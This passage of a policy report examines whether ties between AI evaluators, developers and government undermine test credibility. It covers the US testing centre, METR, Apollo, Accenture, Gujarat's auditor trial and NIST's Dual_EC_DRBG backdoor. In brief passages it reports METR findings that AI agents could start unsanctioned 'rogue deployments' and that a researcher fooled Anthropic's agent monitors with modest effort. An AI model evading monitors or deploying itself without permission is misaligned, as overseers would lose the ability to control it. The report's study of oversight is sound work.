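Commerce and the White House explained the arrangement differently. The Commerce official described an invitation from Lutnick, which suggests cooperation. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. Both accounts could be true, since Lutnick might have invited the White House in when relations were already difficult.

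In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. This may be the October plan taking effect, or a looser version of it. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

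This informality makes responsibility hard to trace. Suppose the centre finds that an unreleased American model can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Its officials could tell Kratsios and Cairncross that afternoon instead of waiting for the news to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department. But either man could then say the finding should stay private without signing anything, and Raman and Lutnick would still be formally responsible for the decision.

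The president's Super Intelligence Force may also affect the centre's work. Duster (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Its three vice-chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. None of the four leaders comes from NIST, although the force's report to the president is supposed to cover standards for advanced models.

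### More influence, or less independence?

Supporters of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry.

The hope that the centre will gain influence has some basis, because it had little under the old arrangement. Its tests apparently had little effect on the government's decision to act against Anthropic in June. NDTV also pointed out that the White House left the centre out of the Gold Eagle cybersecurity clearinghouse in July, although the Commerce Department took part. Officials who work beside Kratsios and Cairncross would at least hear about such plans earlier.

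Kratsios has also supported the centre in public. At a House hearing in July 2026, he said it was hard to recruit testers who could earn much more in the private sector, and that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The only extra money reported is the technology loan, and the centre's regular funding has not risen since fiscal 2024. The president's next budget request will be a better test of Kratsios's support than his remarks at the hearing.

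The critics fear that test results will be withheld or altered. There is fairly good evidence of withholding, since the Journal and Transformer both reported that the administration stopped the reports. The Journal named Cairncross as one of the officials responsible, and he is also one of the two men to whom the centre's officials were due to report. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result. Altering one would be riskier than withholding it, because the developer knows how its model performed and the centre's own staff could leak the original.

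Withholding findings can still mislead people, even if every published figure is correct. If the centre publishes reports on Chinese models but not on American ones, readers will learn a lot about the weaknesses of the Chinese models and little about those of the American ones.

Both sides could be right. The centre might become more useful to the president and less useful to everyone else, which would suit a classified advisory unit but not one whose results companies and the public are supposed to rely on.

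The White House could see findings early without controlling their publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for instance, gives the president's economic advisers the monthly jobs figures shortly before releasing them on a date set well in advance, and the advisers can't change or delay them. When President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report, the figures were already public. The centre's reports would need more flexibility because some findings are dangerous to publish, but a publication deadline could work in much the same way.

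## Do ties between evaluators, developers and government make test results less credible?

Ties can make a test result less accurate and, separately, give other people less reason to believe it. An evaluator whose husband owns shares in a developer may report the right score, but people who can't rerun the test still have good reason to doubt it. An evaluator with no ties may set up the model badly and publish a wrong score that people trust.

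Outsiders can influence an evaluator through money, access to models, future jobs, shared beliefs and political control. The public evidence that such ties reduce trust in AI evaluations is much stronger than the evidence that they have changed any scores.

### Money

An evaluator that needs a developer's fees has a reason to please the developer. It might stop looking for problems once the model has passed, leave out an awkward test, or describe a bad result mildly. It probably won't invent a score, because the developer and other testers could notice. Contracts and accounts record the payments, so money is easier to trace than the other influences, as long as the evaluator discloses it.

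METR, the non-profit that grew out of Paul Christiano's evaluation team, takes no fees for assessing companies' models. METR says most of its money comes from donors, including foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* says it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The rule doesn't mention the companies' investors, who would also gain from a favourable report.

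AI companies give METR free tokens for using their models. METR needs some of these to test the models, but it also uses tokens for its own research and engineering, which amounts to a subsidy. A developer could threaten to withdraw the tokens. METR calls them "significant", and publishing their value each year would help readers judge how much METR depends on them.

METR says that in its reports on companies it will disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. Outsiders can only partly check whether it does. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which apply to information about its funding and relationships with developers as well as about unreleased models.

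Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, takes the opposite approach to fees. It says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. It refuses any payment that depends on the result, and any separate grant or investment from an organisation it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in that organisation stay out of the evaluation. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but Apollo may still hope that a satisfied client will hire it again.

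Accenture, a consulting firm, has closer commercial ties to the company it assesses. It is Anthropic's first "embedded" evaluator, so its staff work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two companies had already announced a partnership in December 2025, which includes a shared business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

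Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for evaluators, including that they should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so it could easily survive without Anthropic's fees. But an Accenture team that embarrassed Anthropic might damage the two companies' joint business, and the team's managers would know that.

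### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid its auditors

The best evidence on payment comes from pollution control in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant studied chose and paid a private firm to take the measurements. The state had some safeguards. For example, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports.

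Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose half of them for a two-year trial with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
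- A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the readings, and auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention. The researchers estimated that proper measurements at most of the plants would cost more than the average price of an audit, so some auditors were probably skipping some of them.

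The reform cut the rate of false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants reduced theirs the most.

Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the main problem was incentives rather than a few dishonest firms, so screening auditors more carefully would probably not have solved it.

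The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much random assignment or the central pool would have achieved alone. They also caution that the findings may not apply to other industries.

The results apply best to AI evaluators that developers choose and pay, such as Accenture, and to the licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act, whom developers would hire. They apply much less to METR and the centre, which take no fees for testing.

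The 29% figure from Gujarat does not predict the rate for AI evaluators, even paid ones. Gujarat's auditors were selling a cheap formality to hundreds of plants, whereas an AI evaluator that distorted its results could ruin its reputation in a tiny field. But a small distortion is easier to hide in AI testing, because two honest evaluators can get different scores from the same model, while a second visit to a factory can usually show whether a pollution reading was wrong.

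### Access

A developer decides who can test an unreleased model, for how long and with what information. An evaluator that fears losing access might accept too short a deadline, choose milder words or agree to cut a finding. Outsiders seldom see the access agreements and changes between drafts that would show this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually negotiate a separate contract for each assessment and can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication. Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that would benefit from more auditing, but their experience also puts them in a good position to describe these arrangements.

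METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about METR's terms with the developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. None of the companies could veto the public report, although some had that power under earlier agreements with METR. They could redact private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. They could also leave the project silently at any point before they approved the use of their information.

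The most worrying term is the one that let companies leave silently. Suppose five companies had joined, and the one with the weakest safeguards had left after seeing METR's private report on it. METR could then have described the other four accurately and still made the industry look safer than it was. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a silent exit would leave no public evidence.

METR nonetheless published findings unfavorable to the companies. It concluded that their AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its systems for monitoring AI agents "with modest effort". It also reports, more reassuringly, that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered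 the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

METR's new arrangement with Anthropic, announced in October 2026, is stronger in some ways. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic can't forbid publication and can ask for redactions only in categories it set in advance.

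Anthropic's staff can share almost everything except user data, legal information and details of how its models are built. The last of these exclusions could matter a lot. In its earlier work, METR used information about the models' design to conclude that the most capable ones could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them down, which helped to show that monitoring their written reasoning was likely to work. METR would need at least an assurance on this point to reach the same conclusion about a future model.

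OpenAI's arrangements were less advanced. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI had just fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the firings, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, and an embedded evaluator learns much less if staff won't talk freely.

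### Future jobs

A government tester who hopes to work for a developer may avoid embarrassing it. He may instead look harder for flaws, because a company might prefer to hire someone who has shown he can find serious ones. Research on other agencies has found both patterns. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms that defended companies had tended to be tougher on such companies.

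When a government evaluator takes a job at an AI developer, the move is usually public, but the date they first discussed the job is not. Elizabeth Kelly, who later went to work for Anthropic, led the centre when it signed its 2024 agreement with the company and tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No public evidence suggests that she was discussing a job there during the tests, and the results do not appear biased in Anthropic's favour, since they included many successful jailbreaks. If the dates of any job talks had been published, readers would not have to infer her impartiality from the results.

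People also move from developers into government, as Christiano and Collin Burns did. UK AISI hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI. Such people may still have friends at their old company, own shares in it, or want to return. They may also know where its safety work is weakest.

### Shared beliefs

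An evaluator's beliefs about AI can affect which tests they choose and how they describe the results. This was the most prominent worry about Christiano. Financial records don't show these beliefs, so outsiders have to look for a pattern in those choices and descriptions over several years.

METR says openly that humanity could lose control of AI, and some of its donors probably support it because they agree. This explains why it studies autonomous agents rather than, for instance, biased hiring software, but this choice of subject needn't bias the results.

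METR has published findings that don't suit people worried about fast AI progress. It found in a randomised trial that experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them. It also reported that internal agents in early 2026 could not make a rogue deployment very hard to shut down. An organisation that only wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to publish these findings, though they don't prove that METR is neutral.

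Shared beliefs are a bigger problem when one evaluator checks another. UK AISI funds METR and works with it, and the two recruit from the same small field. If they shared a blind spot, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

### Political control

A government can influence its own testers by deciding what they study, what they publish and who leads them. Signs of such influence would be missing reports, sudden changes in subject, and differences between the testers' draft and the public version. The clearest example in AI testing so far came in June 2026, when the White House halted the centre's public reports. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" making policy.

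UK AISI is close to political power too. Transformer reports that Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Leung's two jobs probably help the institute's findings reach the prime minister. But if she advised him to welcome a new model and the institute then found a serious danger in it, the finding would make her advice look bad. Someone else at the institute should then decide whether to publish the finding.

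### How NIST adopted a suspect algorithm

NIST's best-known failure of independence involved the NSA and Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm for generating the random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

Dual_EC_DRBG used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step the generator held a secret number, s, and used the point sQ to produce its output and the point sP to produce its next secret number. If the person who chose the points knew a number e such that P = eQ, they could take sQ from the output, multiply it by e to get sP, and then predict every later output. The output left out a few digits of sQ, but a computer could quickly try all the possibilities. For an outsider who didn't know e, the calculation would be practically impossible.

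The NSA supplied the algorithm and the points. Cryptographers warned during drafting that the points might hide such a backdoor, and that the output was slightly less random than it should be. NIST responded by adding a way to generate different points, but it still recommended the originals, and products had to use them to get its official validation. NIST's staff later explained that the Pentagon was already using the algorithm and that they had thought a backdoor unlikely.

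NIST published the algorithm in 2006. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly showed how a backdoor in it could work. NIST did not tell people to stop using the algorithm until September 2013, when news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had deliberately planted a backdoor in it. By the 2014 review, more than 50 validated cryptographic modules included the algorithm.

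NIST's director asked its outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate, and the committee recruited seven experts from universities, companies and a standards organisation. The committee's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) recommended more openness and more in-house experts. It said NIST could ask for the NSA's advice but had to be able to "assess it and reject it when warranted". According to the minutes, NIST said its mistake was asking whether there was a backdoor, when it should have asked whether to adopt an algorithm that could have one.

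The experts on the review could explain NIST's conduct better than the NSA's. Nobody from the NSA attended the main meeting, and the experts could see communications between the two agencies only after the NSA had cleared them.

In a talk titled *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, NIST cryptographer John Kelsey (2015) listed the causes: reliance on the NSA for expertise that NIST lacked, a drafting committee that dismissed outside criticism, an advocate for the algorithm on that committee, and poor records. NIST had also credited some NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements. It promised to name such co-authors as authors in future and to answer every public comment in public. Kelsey thought such changes were mostly not enough by themselves, and put more weight on hiring independent experts and changing the agency's culture.

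Dual_EC_DRBG was a proposed tool, not a test result, so the comparison with AI evaluation is imperfect. The closest parallel in AI evaluation is the classified hacking benchmark that the June 2026 executive order told the NSA and other agencies to develop. If the centre relied on that benchmark without enough experts to check it, it would repeat one of NIST's old mistakes. Shumow and Ferguson could study Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published it, but outside researchers could not check a classified benchmark for flaws.

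### Has a tie biased an AI evaluation?

A convincing demonstration would resemble the Gujarat trial. Evaluators with ties to a developer and evaluators without them would test the same model in the same way. The public evidence on AI is weaker.

The most direct evidence comes from METR, which said of its own pilot that its need for good relationships with companies affected the project's design and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to oppose. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

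METR presented these decisions as effects of its relationships, so it would presumably have made some of them differently if its access had been guaranteed. The ties therefore affected what the report contained, although leaving out a claim that you can't defend is ordinary good practice. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it changed a score. The readers most affected were those who wanted to know which company had the weakest safeguards.

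The FrontierMath episode shows how a tie can harm trust without any proof that it changed a result. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on this set of very hard mathematics problems, which the research organisation Epoch AI had built. Epoch revealed only afterwards that OpenAI had funded the work, and it later confirmed that the company had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them. The following April, the released o3 scored about 10% in Epoch's own test. OpenAI's earlier test had used a different version of the model and more computing power, so the gap doesn't show that anyone cheated. But OpenAI's funding was a reason to doubt the first score, and people had accepted that score without knowing about the funding because Epoch hadn't disclosed it.

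For the centre, the public evidence is of withheld reports, not of altered scores.

### The case for hiring people with ties

The practical argument for appointing Christiano applies to the whole field. If the centre refused to hire anyone who had worked for a developer or evaluation organisation, it would lose much of the expertise it needs to get accurate results.

Inexperienced evaluators also tend to underestimate what a model can do. Suppose a model can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks when an expert sets it up well. A beginner with no ties to the developer might get it to solve only 30% and report that it is fairly safe. A former employee of the developer might get 50% and be tempted to play down the result. The beginner's mistake is worse for the public and just as convenient for the company. Ties are also easier to disclose than incompetence, because evaluators who miss something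 usually don't know it.

Beth Barnes, who runs METR, says developers' safety claims increasingly depend on details of how they train their models, so METR needs people who might otherwise work for those developers and has to compete with them on pay. The centre has to compete for the same people on a government pay scale.

The history of Dual_EC_DRBG supports this argument. NIST had too few experts of its own in the relevant mathematics, which is partly why it deferred to the NSA. Similarly, a testing centre without anyone who had built a frontier model would have to rely on the developer to explain how its model worked, and might not notice when the explanation was wrong.

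This is a good argument for hiring people with ties, but not for letting them work on everything. A former Anthropic researcher can test OpenAI's models. It is harder to justify putting her in charge of a report on Anthropic six months after she left, because even if she is honest, readers can't verify it. If nearly everyone at the centre came from the same three companies, there might be nobody to replace her.

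### Which safeguards would help?

| Channel | Suitable safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A common fund pays evaluators, and an outside body assigns them at random | Few qualified evaluators to choose from |
| Access | Standard terms, with public notice of withdrawals and redactions | A developer can still refuse a voluntary test |
| Future jobs | Recusal when job talks begin, and waiting periods | Long waits discourage good applicants |
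| Shared beliefs | Published methods, and repetition by a second institute | The second institute may share the beliefs |
| Political control | Publication deadlines, and a record of any changes | Officials can still cut the budget or dismiss the director |

**Pooled funding and random assignment** address the problem that Duflo and colleagues studied. Large developers could pay into a fund according to their revenue, and a public body could choose the evaluator for each model at random. With only three or four qualified organisations, a developer could often guess which one it would get. The main benefits would remain, because the developer still couldn't dismiss an evaluator for a bad report or choose a lenient one.

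Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying evaluators that make them less dependent on developers. They also want compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that has overseen public companies' auditors since 2002. That board can investigate and fine audit firms, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Copying it would therefore leave in place the conflict of interest that the Gujarat reform removed.

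Waiting periods could apply to moves in both directions, as Brundage and colleagues propose. Federal law already bars many senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, but it generally lets them take a job with a company they oversaw. A ban on all moves from developers to the centre would lose too much expertise, since a researcher's knowledge of frontier models can be out of date within a year. The centre would do better to hire her immediately and keep her away from her former employer's models for that year. A longer wait is easier to justify for a director, who can't avoid dealing with the leading developers and whose neutrality matters more to outsiders.

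Any recusals should be public and dated, so that outsiders can check them.

**A second institute could repeat some of the tests**, like the repeat visits in Gujarat. If UK AISI reran a random 20% of another evaluator's tests, an evaluator that had distorted ten results would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them rerun (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Each rerun would catch only large distortions, because scores can differ by a few points without any distortion, as GLM-5.2's did between two reports in July 2026. The institutes would also need to save their settings and logs and let each other see private test questions.

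An evaluator with no ties could still reach wrong results if the developer misled it. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits and think the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, so even the best evaluators currently have to take some of what a developer tells them on trust.

Protecting reports from political editing requires rules about both the text and the timing. The centre could send each finished report to security officials, who would have two weeks to request redactions in a few fixed categories, such as details that would help an attacker. It would then publish the report with the number of redactions and the reason for each. NIST's outside advisory committee could check a sample of the originals, much as it arranged for experts to examine the cryptography work in 2014.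 Members would need security clearances for some reports, and Congress would have to require the checks to keep them going under a director who disliked them.

The limits on redaction would resemble those Anthropic accepted for METR in October 2026. No public rule gave the centre similar protection from the White House.
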